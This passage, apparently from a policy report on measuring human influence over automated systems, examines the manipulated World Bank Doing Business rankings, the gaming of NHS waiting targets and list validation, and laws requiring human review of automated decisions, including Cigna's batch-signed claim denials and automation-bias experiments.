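Shanta Devarajan, who was then senior director of the Bank's development economics department, replied on a World Bank blog that India had carried out eight reforms that year, more than almost any other country, and that its result was due to them. Sandefur accepted that India had reformed. The two claims are compatible, because many countries had similar scores and a small change in score could move a country many places. India's laws did change, but the 30-place rise is a very poor measure of how much. The recalculation doesn't cover the rises in the next two editions.

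### Official times and what firms reported

Even a correctly calculated rank would have reflected only the written rules. The Bank also runs the Enterprise Surveys, in which real firms report how long procedures took them. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared these times with the official times in Doing Business for getting a construction permit, getting an operating licence and clearing imports through customs. Across countries, the two were almost unrelated. Firms usually reported much shorter times than the official ones, and their answers varied widely even within a country, where the rules were the same.

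The explanation is that many firms make deals with officials instead of following the rules. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), an earlier study of Africa, found that the gap between rules and practice grew with the official burden. Strict rules give officials more to bargain with, and firms pay to avoid the rules.

Suppose the law makes a permit take 180 days, but nine firms in ten pay someone to get it in 20. The average wait is then 36 days. If the government halves the official time to 90 days, its score for this indicator improves greatly, but the average wait falls only to 27 days, and nine firms in ten still wait 20 days. The reform is worth having because the tenth firm is much better off, but the score mostly measures what happens to the honest minority.

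Evidence on Indian firms is patchier. In 2017 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and the IDFC Institute published a survey in which manufacturers said that setting up a business took 118 days on average, compared with about 26 in *Doing Business*. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a factory needs more approvals than the Bank's standard firm. The survey also came before India's largest rises in the ranking.

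In the 2020 edition, the Bank's estimate of what creditors recover from a failed company in India jumped from 26.5 to 71.6 cents on the dollar. India had passed a new insolvency law in 2016, which made reorganisation the most likely outcome for the Bank's model company, a viable firm in financial trouble. By the time of the 2020 edition, more than 2,000 real companies had used the law. The Wire's *India rises 14 places on ease of doing business rankings* reported that courts had approved reorganisation plans for only about 120 of them, while about 470 had begun liquidation and the rest were waiting. By 2024 India's insolvency regulator put recoveries at about a third of creditors' claims in cases that ended in an approved plan. Many real companies were in worse shape than the model one, so the law may have worked reasonably well, but anyone who took 71.6 cents to be what creditors actually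 got would have been badly misled.

These sources show that a rise in the ranking is poor evidence of how much firms gained. They don't rule out gains for Indian firms, because none of them follows the same firms before and after the reforms.

### How the Bank's own staff changed the data

In June 2020 Bank employees reported internally that someone had altered data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank confirmed the irregularities in a review that December and then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. The firm's lawyers interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Their report, by Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, covers four countries:

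| Edition | Country | What staff changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Three data points, in its favour | 78th instead of 85th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | More credit for its law on debts, less time to comply with a new tax | Overtook Jordan as the most improved country |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | Less time to comply with a similar tax | No change in rank |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Three reforms left out | Lost nearly two points and its place among the most improved |

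In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and it needed China's support. Chinese officials told its president, Jim Yong Kim, and other leaders several times that the ranking, which had put China 78th, did not reflect their reforms. The draft of the next edition put China 85th. Kim's aides asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. This would have raised China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected the idea for political reasons. The team also considered counting only the better of China's two cities, but that would have helped China's competitors too.

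Finally, a few managers looked for data points that they could plausibly change without affecting other countries. They chose, among others, one about a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had one like it. The changes raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, which moved it up seven places, back to 78th, and pushed each country it overtook down a place.

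Machen and colleagues attribute the 2020 changes mainly to Simeon Djankov, a founder of *Doing Business* who by then ran the department. He doubted that Azerbaijan's reforms were real and suspected its government of influencing the local experts. His team checked the data and confirmed most of the reforms, but he had three of them left out anyway. In Saudi Arabia's case, the Bank was also selling the government advice, some of it on how to improve its *Doing Business* results, and a better result would make that advice look worth buying.

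Employees told the investigators that they made the changes because they feared for their jobs and had nobody to turn to. Few of the rules for producing the report were in writing, so employees often couldn't point to one that a manager was breaking. Outside governments didn't have to break any rules either, and the investigators stressed that they were not accusing Chinese officials of improper conduct.

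The people named disputed much of this. Kim told the investigators that his staff might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction to raise it. Djankov denied any part in revising China's data and defended his decisions on Azerbaijan. Georgieva, who had since become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in a statement published by the IMF (2021) that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. According to Rappler, she later called the accusations "outrageous and untrue", and her lawyer complained that nobody had told her she was a subject of the investigation. In another Rappler report, Devarajan, who helped to oversee the 2018 edition, said he had never felt any pressure to change China's scores and that the lawyers had used only half of what he told them.

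In October 2021 the IMF's board concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role, and it kept her in office, as Kurtenbach (2021) reported in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*. That decision leaves her personal responsibility unsettled, but the Bank's own review had already confirmed the changes to the data.

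The Bank ended the series on 16 September 2021, the day it released the investigation. Paul Romer, then its chief economist, had warned in January 2018 that changes in method could be used to manipulate the ranking, and had pointed to Chile. He withdrew his remarks after the Bank publicly rebuked him, and resigned the same month.

### Business Ready

The Bank soon announced a successor, now called Business Ready. Its first edition, in October 2024, covered 50 economies, and the 2025 edition covered 101. The Bank scores each of ten topics on three "pillars": the written rules, the public services that help firms follow them, and how efficiently both work in practice. For the third pillar, it combines experts' answers with surveys of firms. The Bank also considers whether a rule benefits society, and it has brought back labour regulation, which it had dropped from *Doing Business* after criticism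 from trade unions and the International Labour Organization.

| Problem with *Doing Business* | What Business Ready does about it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official times bore little relation to practice | Surveys real firms | The Bank surveys each country only about every three years, and experts still supply much of the data |
| Governments chased one number | Publishes scores by topic and pillar, with no overall rank | A newspaper or minister can add up the scores |
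| Managers could change data quietly | Has written procedures and publishes detailed data, so outsiders can repeat the calculations | Outsiders can't easily check an expert judgement |
| The Bank rated governments that own it and buy its advice | Has rules to keep the two kinds of work apart | The governments still own it and still buy advice |

The firm surveys are the most important improvement, because a government can't raise those scores just by rewriting a form in its capital. Dropping the overall rank should also help, although the Bank will probably lose some of the attention that drove reform. The conflict of interest is much harder to remove. *Death of Doing Business Report greatly exaggerated as World Bank announces rebranding* (2021), from the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Bank, objected that the Bank had announced a successor without dealing with its own undemocratic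 governance. Published data would make it easier to catch another case like China's, but the Bank's leaders would still have the same reasons to want a country's score changed.

### Pressure on the governments and on the raters

An index of human influence would face both kinds of pressure. If investors or aid agencies used it, governments would look for the easiest way to raise their scores. If it gave points for requiring public consultation on bills drafted by AI, a government could earn them by opening a website for comments, without reading any of the comments. An index builder would need a check equivalent to the firm surveys, such as asking people who commented whether the bill changed, or comparing bills before and after consultation.

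The raters would also need protection, more than the earlier worry about governments distorting democracy data suggests, because in 2017 China's rank could be raised without anyone in Beijing falsifying data. Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, outside audits and keeping the ranks within the team until the report was final. Keeping the ranks within the team would be easy and would probably have helped most, because Kim's and Georgieva's offices could not have asked for a way to raise China's rank if they had not known it was 85th.

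An audit alone might not have caught the change to China's data, because experts disagreed about the law on secured loans. The change became known only when employees reported it, more than two years after publication. A dated list of late changes would have raised questions sooner, because managers altered the data for a country that had complained, after one of them had approved the final report. Whoever rates human influence should therefore publish every change to the draft scores, with its date and reason. They should also avoid selling advice to the governments they rate, or taking money from AI companies whose products the index covers.

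## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the British government set a four-hour limit on visits to emergency departments in England, and managers whose hospitals missed the target could lose their jobs. This was much stricter than the World Bank's ranking, where a country that did badly risked embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some investment. Because hospitals record when each patient arrives and leaves, and researchers can match these records with later deaths, there is unusually good evidence on the effects of strict enforcement.

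### The four-hour target

Emergency departments in England, usually called A&E (accident and emergency), are part of the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS). The target required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer nearly all A&E patients within four hours of arrival. The required share was 98% from 2004 and later 95%, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the NBER, an American economics institute. Hospitals that missed the target faced a financial penalty.

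The target counted heavily in the "star ratings" that the Department of Health introduced in 2001. These gave each NHS trust, the body that runs a hospital or ambulance service, one score based on about 50 kinds of targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror".

A&E departments in England last met the 95% standard as a group in July 2015. The government kept the standard but set lower interim goals, such as 78% for March 2025, when the actual share was about 75%.

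### How hospitals gamed it

Bevan and Hood list five ways in which hospitals gamed the A&E targets. The evidence for some is much better than for others:

| What hospitals did | Evidence | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moved many patients out just before four hours | A study of recorded waiting times | Doesn't show whether their care was worse |
| Brought in extra staff while the government was measuring | Surveys by the doctors' union | Relies on what doctors reported |
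| Cancelled operations during the same period | The same surveys | The same |
| Kept patients in ambulances outside until A&E could see them in time | Inspections by the health regulator | No count of how often it happened |
| Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds | An inspection of one trust | One trust, and a separate 12-hour limit on waits for a bed |

In 2003 the government judged A&E departments on a single week in March. The extra doctors who worked that week treated real patients, but the results were a poor guide to performance in the other 51 weeks.

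Holding patients in ambulances was worse, because those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. Bevan and Hood cite a newspaper report that a teenage boy died because of a two-hour ambulance delay. One report isn't enough to tell how many people the practice harmed.

The government also set limits on waits for planned treatment. In the most harmful case that Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying any figures, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. According to a parliamentary committee, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

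Some trusts falsified their figures. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that nine trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of these adjustments were mistakes by junior staff. Five of the nine cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders. In 2002 another auditor spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

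Nobody audited the figures routinely, so the extent of gaming is unknown. Bevan and Hood call this lack of auditing the "audit hole" and suggest that a suspicious observer might think ministers preferred not to look. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of trusts were gaming.

Patient surveys provide a rough audit of the hospitals' figures. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of A&E patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Some of the gap may come from patients misremembering or counting time that the hospitals didn't. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients also reported an improvement, though a smaller one than the official figures suggested.

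### What a spike just before the limit shows

Ambulance services also had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The regulator found evidence that response times had been "corrected" in a third of ambulance trusts. Bevan and Hood show a graph of such times, with a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. Normally one would expect the number of responses to fall gradually, with slightly fewer at nine minutes than at eight.

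Economists call such a cluster *bunching*. It is strong evidence that people are responding to a target, but it doesn't prove that they are cheating. An ambulance crew in traffic can hardly choose to arrive after 7 minutes 55 seconds instead of 8 minutes 30, so a large spike just under eight minutes is most likely due to altered records. But a doctor who notices that a patient has been in A&E for three hours and 40 minutes can hurry, so bunching at four hours might come from false records, careless decisions or faster care. Researchers need to know what happened to the patients to tell these apart.

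### Evidence that the target saved lives

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the bunching to study this. Put simply, they drew a smooth curve through the numbers of patients leaving A&E at times well before and well after four hours, then extended it across the period around the limit. The curve estimates how many patients would have left at each time without the target. Similar curves estimate how many would have been admitted to a ward or died.

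Suppose the curves predict that, of 2,000 patients who leave at around four hours, 1,200 would leave just before the limit and 50 would die within a month. If 1,700 actually leave just before the limit and 43 die, then the target made 500 patients leave earlier, and deaths in the whole group were 14% lower than expected. Because this method counts deaths in the whole group, researchers don't need to know which 500 patients doctors hurried.

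These numbers are invented, but Gruber and colleagues also found a 14% fall in mortality among affected patients. The target shortened these patients' time in A&E by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated them more intensively and admitted more of them, which costs money, but Gruber and colleagues judge the reduction in deaths worth the cost.

Mortality is a good check here because a hospital can't prevent a death by falsely recording that a patient left after three hours and 58 minutes. If hospitals had only altered the recorded times, mortality would not have fallen.

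The main assumption is that, without the target, departures and deaths would have changed smoothly around four hours. This is plausible, since four hours has no special medical significance. The method also requires that the target didn't affect the care of patients who weren't near the limit, which is more doubtful. If doctors neglected new arrivals to deal with patients near the limit, the curve would already include the harm, and the study would miss it. It would also miss harm to people waiting at home for an ambulance that was parked outside a hospital.

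The reason fewer patients died is less certain. Patients might have benefited from shorter waits or from being admitted. In a VoxEU column, the researchers report that mortality fell more in groups whose waits fell more, but not in groups with more extra admissions. They note that this comparison is not causal.

Other evidence suggests that long waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a study of more than 5 million patients in England from 2016 to 2018. There was one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. This is weaker evidence than the bunching study, because patients who wait longest may differ from others in ways that researchers can't fully allow for.

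### England compared with the rest of the United Kingdom

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also have tax-funded health services, but they did not publish star ratings or tie direct penalties to a few key targets, so their waiting times are a useful comparison with England's. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had officially waited more than 12 months for a planned operation, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Waits in England had fallen sharply since 2000, while those in the other three countries had generally not improved.

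Auditors found far too few false records to explain a gap of this size, though they probably missed some. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010) and concluded that the English targets had shortened waits without drawing effort away from less closely monitored care. Their finding is about the average, so it is compatible with serious harm in particular places, such as the eye clinic.

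For A&E, the main comparison is between England before and after the targets. The share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, even though more people were coming. Comparing waits between countries is harder because the definitions differ. Until recently, Wales allowed "clinical exceptions" to the recorded wait. The Welsh Government's *Cabinet Minister for Health and Care response to latest NHS activity* (2026) announced that waiting times would now cover all time in the department, including observation, recovery and waiting for transport.

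### Why hospitals did both

Waiting time is closely related to patients' need for prompt treatment. Someone with a serious infection benefits from quick treatment whether or not anyone measures the wait, so a manager could meet the target in ways that helped patients, such as hiring doctors, speeding up blood tests or finding beds sooner. When these were too slow or too expensive, the manager could keep patients waiting in ambulances outside instead. Both approaches counted equally towards the target, and many hospitals probably used some of each.

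Few indicators of human influence are as close to what they are supposed to measure as waiting times are. Suppose a benefits agency had to give everyone who challenged an automated decision an answer from a human official within three days. Applicants do need a quick answer, and the agency could meet the target by hiring more officials. But it could also meet it by telling its existing officials to confirm every decision without reading the file. An audit would have to check whether applicants with good grounds for a challenge got their decisions changed.

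A limit also gives hospitals no reason to hurry once a patient has passed it. Hospitals can improve their figures by treating someone who has been in A&E for three and a half hours, but not by treating someone who has been there for nine. This was a minor problem when 5% of patients exceeded the limit, but it matters much more when a quarter do.

### A&E waits and the return of league tables

In October 2026, more than 170,000 people waited over 12 hours in A&E, according to the president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, quoted in *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* (Church, 2026). This was about 7% of the month's attendances, which passed 2.5 million for the first time. *Few improvements in A&E* (Healthcare Today, 2026) reports that the National Audit Office found improvements in A&E to be smaller and slower than hoped.

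NHS England, which runs the service, emphasised a different figure in *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers within four hours* (2026): the number of patients seen within four hours. A record number can be misleading when attendances are also at a record. If attendances rise from 2.4 million to 2.5 million while the share of patients who leave within four hours falls from 75% to 74%, the number who leave in time still rises from 1.80 million to 1.85 million. In a November announcement, *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026), NHS England's medical director called the number of patients seen within four hours "high", but the announcement gave no percentage.

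The government has also brought back public rankings. In September 2025 NHS England began publishing quarterly league tables of trusts, based on A&E waits, waits for planned treatment, patient safety, finances and other measures. Moorfields, an eye hospital in London, came top of the first table for hospital trusts, and the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in King's Lynn came bottom. High-ranking trusts get more freedom over their spending.

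The tables include the share of A&E patients who wait more than 12 hours, which gives hospitals a reason not to neglect patients who have already waited more than four. But a trust in deficit can't be in the top two of the four performance groups, however good its care. Patients could easily take a low rank as a sign of poor care when it partly reflects the trust's finances. The star ratings had a similar weakness. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

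### Paying hospitals to remove patients from the waiting list

The government has promised that by the end of this parliament 92% of patients will wait less than 18 weeks for planned treatment. In September 2026 the share was almost 66%, the highest for five years. The waiting list fell from a record 7.77 million in September 2023 to 7.11 million in March 2026, but rose to 7.38 million by September, according to COVER's *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026). These figures count referrals, and one patient may have several.

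Hospitals can shorten the waiting list by treating people, or by checking it for entries that shouldn't be there, which the NHS calls *validation*. The first step, according to NHS England's *Validation toolkit and guidance* (2022), is to look for errors such as duplicate entries or patients already having treatment. Hospitals may also ask patients whether they still want to be seen. Trust the Evidence's *The NHS's Waiting List Purge*, a critical blog post, quotes a letter warning patients that if they didn't reply, they might be removed "following clinical review".

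An accurate waiting list is useful, but removing patients who have waited longer than 18 weeks also improves the 18-week figure. If 62 out of 100 patients have waited less than 18 weeks and a hospital removes five of the others, the share rises from 62% to 65% (62 out of 95). The new figure is more accurate if those five no longer needed treatment, but if they did, the hospital has improved its figure by removing patients it should have treated.

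In 2025 the government began paying hospitals for validation, at £33 for each "clock stop" (the end of a recorded wait) above an agreed baseline. Stuart Andrew, the Conservative health spokesman, collected ministers' answers to MPs' questions about validation in an annex to a letter to the statistics regulator (Andrew (2026)). The payments came to £32.5 million in the year to March 2026, which would cover about 986,000 extra clock stops. But the health department told MPs that it held no central count of removals through validation.

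#### How much removals reduced the list

The official statistics show some of these removals indirectly. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) gives the formula

unreported removals = list at start + new waits − completed waits − list at end

Suppose the waiting list starts at 7.30 million. Another 1.70 million waits begin, and hospitals report completing 1.45 million. The list should then be 7.55 million. If it is still 7.30 million, there were 250,000 unreported removals, about 15% of all removals.

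From April to November 2025, 14.3% of removals from the waiting list were unreported, compared with an average of 17% before the pandemic. Paul reports in *NHS 'removing patients from waiting lists'* that NHS England cites this lower share in its defence and says it would be "completely misleading" to credit removals for the shorter list. NHS England instead credits record numbers of appointments, tests and scans.

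But the percentage of removals that are unreported doesn't show how much of the reduction they caused. In the example, only 15% of removals are unreported, but without them the list would have grown by 250,000. Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* appears to confuse the share of removals with the share of the reduction when it reports that the department attributed 15% of the reduction to unreported removals.

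During a "sprint" from April to June 2025, hospitals removed about 250,000 more entries from the waiting list than in the same period a year earlier. This is nearly as large as the 260,000 fall in the list since June 2024 that NHS England reported to HSJ, a magazine for health managers. The sprint probably explains a good part of that fall, but not necessarily all of it, because hospitals would have removed some of these entries later anyway.

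#### How many removals were correct

NHS England knows the reason for only about 113,000 of the unreported removals in 2025, under 4% of the likely total for the year:

| Reason, 2025 | Unreported removals with a known reason | Reported completed waits |
|---|---|---|
| Patient started treatment | 49% | 50% |
| Decision not to treat | 23% | 29% |
| Patient missed the first appointment | 11% | 1% |

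The similarity suggests that many unreported removals are treatments that hospitals recorded late. At least 73% of unreported removals also involved some outpatient or inpatient care. But hospitals that record a reason may also be more careful about whom they remove, so the other 96% could differ.

The table also weakens the government's defence. Karin Smyth, then the minister responsible, told Parliament that over 85% of removals result from "patient care" (Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists* (2026)). Reported completed waits make up roughly that share of removals, but only about half of them ended because treatment started. Others ended because the patient declined treatment, missed an appointment or died.

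These data don't show how many people hospitals removed by mistake. Ministers have described safeguards, such as clinical oversight and letters to patients, but have given no figures for wrongful removals. The regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), replied to Andrew that the statistics meet official standards but do not clearly separate patients who were treated from those removed without treatment. The statistics also don't show who later rejoined the list. Neither critics nor the government can therefore show how common wrongful removals are. If 2% of the 250,000 extra removals in the sprint were mistakes, hospitals would have wrongly closed 5,000 referrals.

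NHS England could draw a random sample of 2,000 removals from the waiting list and ask the patients and their doctors whether treatment was still needed. It could also pay hospitals for each entry they check, whether or not they remove it. Some hospitals would then check carelessly, but they would no longer earn more by removing a patient than by keeping one.

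## Laws that require a human to approve automated decisions

Laws on automated decisions usually require only that a person takes part. Of the measures of human influence in use, this is probably the easiest to check, because an official can look for a signature. But people can sign decisions they haven't read, so it is very easy to meet the requirement without giving anyone influence.

### European rules

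Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand that a human look at the decision and can contest it.

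The word "solely" is a weak point because a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every automated refusal and claim that its decisions were only partly automated. European data protection authorities reject this reading and say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than "just a token gesture". It is much harder to say how much involvement is enough. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of those seven defines it precisely.

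In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a loophole in EU law in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a woman's loan application after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

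The ruling depends on which step changes the outcome, as Dahl's measure of power does. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores and 5% of those with high scores, whichever clerk handles the file. A low score then raises the probability of refusal by 90 percentage points, while the choice of clerk barely affects it, even though a clerk signs every letter. But the court gave no number for "strongly", so a bank might tell its clerks to approve a few low-scoring applicants just to show that clerks can overrule the score.

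The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other features, at least two people must separately confirm a match. If each would catch 15% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 28%. But both look at the same pair of photographs, so they would often miss the same false matches and catch fewer than that.

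The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for some systems.

### California's rule on insurance denials

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states regulate particular decisions. In California, insurers denied about a quarter of health claims in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). The state already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. The Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024 added rules for software. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*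 (2024) says a licensed professional must still make an individual decision for each patient. State regulators can fine insurers that break these rules, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

Before the new law took effect in January 2025, a case about the older rule had shown that a doctor's signature can mean very little.

### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but his insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The Cigna doctor who signed the denial letter signed about 60,000 denials that month, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported in March 2023.

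Their investigation described a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It compared each bill with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. Bills that didn't match went to Cigna's doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if each denial had taken five minutes.

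The savings came partly from this speed. Denying a claim after the usual review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. The duty to have a doctor review denials had therefore protected patients with small bills mainly because reviews were expensive. Doctors still signed the denials, but signing them in batches removed most of the expense. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million.

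Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. It would have been hard to document one without a test. Seven months after the disputed test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a statement in which the company said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna added that nobody goes without care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim.

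It is true that a list matching diagnoses to tests is much simpler than what most people now call AI, and that some of the denied tests were probably unnecessary. But neither point rebuts the main charge that doctors signed medical decisions without making them. Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm matters little under California's new law, which covers other software too.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

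Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let two others go ahead. One relies on a promise in Cigna's health plans that a medical director will decide what is medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, since they approved the denials. Judge Dale Drozd replied that the promise doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The other claim relies on California's older rule. Drozd found that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request could not oversee the algorithm, let alone replace it.

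At that stage the judge had to assume the patients' account was true, so he did not find that Cigna had done any of this. He also barred three of the six plaintiffs from challenging PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims and they had no evidence that it had. Patients rarely know how an insurer reviewed their claim. Randall Rentsch, one of the remaining plaintiffs, says he learned about the system only from ProPublica, five years after Cigna denied his claim.

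In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before signing. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

A third plaintiff withdrew on 12 August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By 24 August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to apply to represent all affected customers. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. More than three years after the first complaint, there had been no trial on the 1.2-second figure or on whether so short a time was legal.

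### Why human oversight may not work

Cigna's doctors apparently didn't try to review the claims. Green argues, more worryingly, that people often can't oversee algorithms even when they try, and that rules requiring oversight can then do harm by making faulty systems look safe.

Much of his evidence is about automation bias. Police in London, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Other people overrule algorithms too often, or for bad reasons. American judges often ignored advice to release defendants before trial, and several studies found that they were harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

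Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, but they then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

Green's main example of false reassurance is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have given the same one without COMPAS. But there is no reason to use the program unless it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, the court's doubts about its accuracy still matter.

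Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who adopt a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy work by his investigators, though he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considered the people who chose to adopt such a system more to blame than the officers who believed it.

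His evidence is strong, but some research points the other way. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of child neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate. For a time, a fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores were affected. They had other information about the families, while Cigna's doctors had no comparable information when they signed a batch.

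### Recent experiments on reviewers

Experiments from 2025 mostly support Green. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow it as those advised by one designed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have had little interest in looking for discrimination.

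In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen job applicants for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or when its recommendations showed no racial bias, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, people chose that group up to 90% of the time. The applicants were similarly qualified, so people had little reason to reject the advice in any single case. A reviewer who sees one file at a time would probably miss the bias too, because it would be visible only across many cases.

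Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, they scored about 62% on those. So the bad advice lowered their scores, but they often resisted it. This was a small study of written cases, and doctors with a full waiting room might resist less.

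People are also less likely to reject a system's suggestions when doing so takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. An agency that requires staff to justify overrides in writing, but not approvals, could be discouraging overrides in the same way.

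### The case for keeping the rules

The best defence of human-review rules is that, besides catching errors, they let courts examine how a decision was made. Cigna's customers could sue over how the company reviewed their claims because California required a doctor to decide and Cigna's plans promised that one would. If the law had let software deny claims, the patients could have argued only about whether each denial was correct, and few people will do that over a $350 bill.

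Real review also makes organisations depend on people, which matters if Kulveit and colleagues are right that this dependence protects human influence. An insurer that needs thousands of hours of doctors' time to deny claims has to employ doctors who know enough to object. People also sometimes notice failures that nobody planned for, as in Allegheny County. Judges can strengthen a weak rule by examining whether the person who approved a decision really made it, as the SCHUFA ruling and Drozd's order show.

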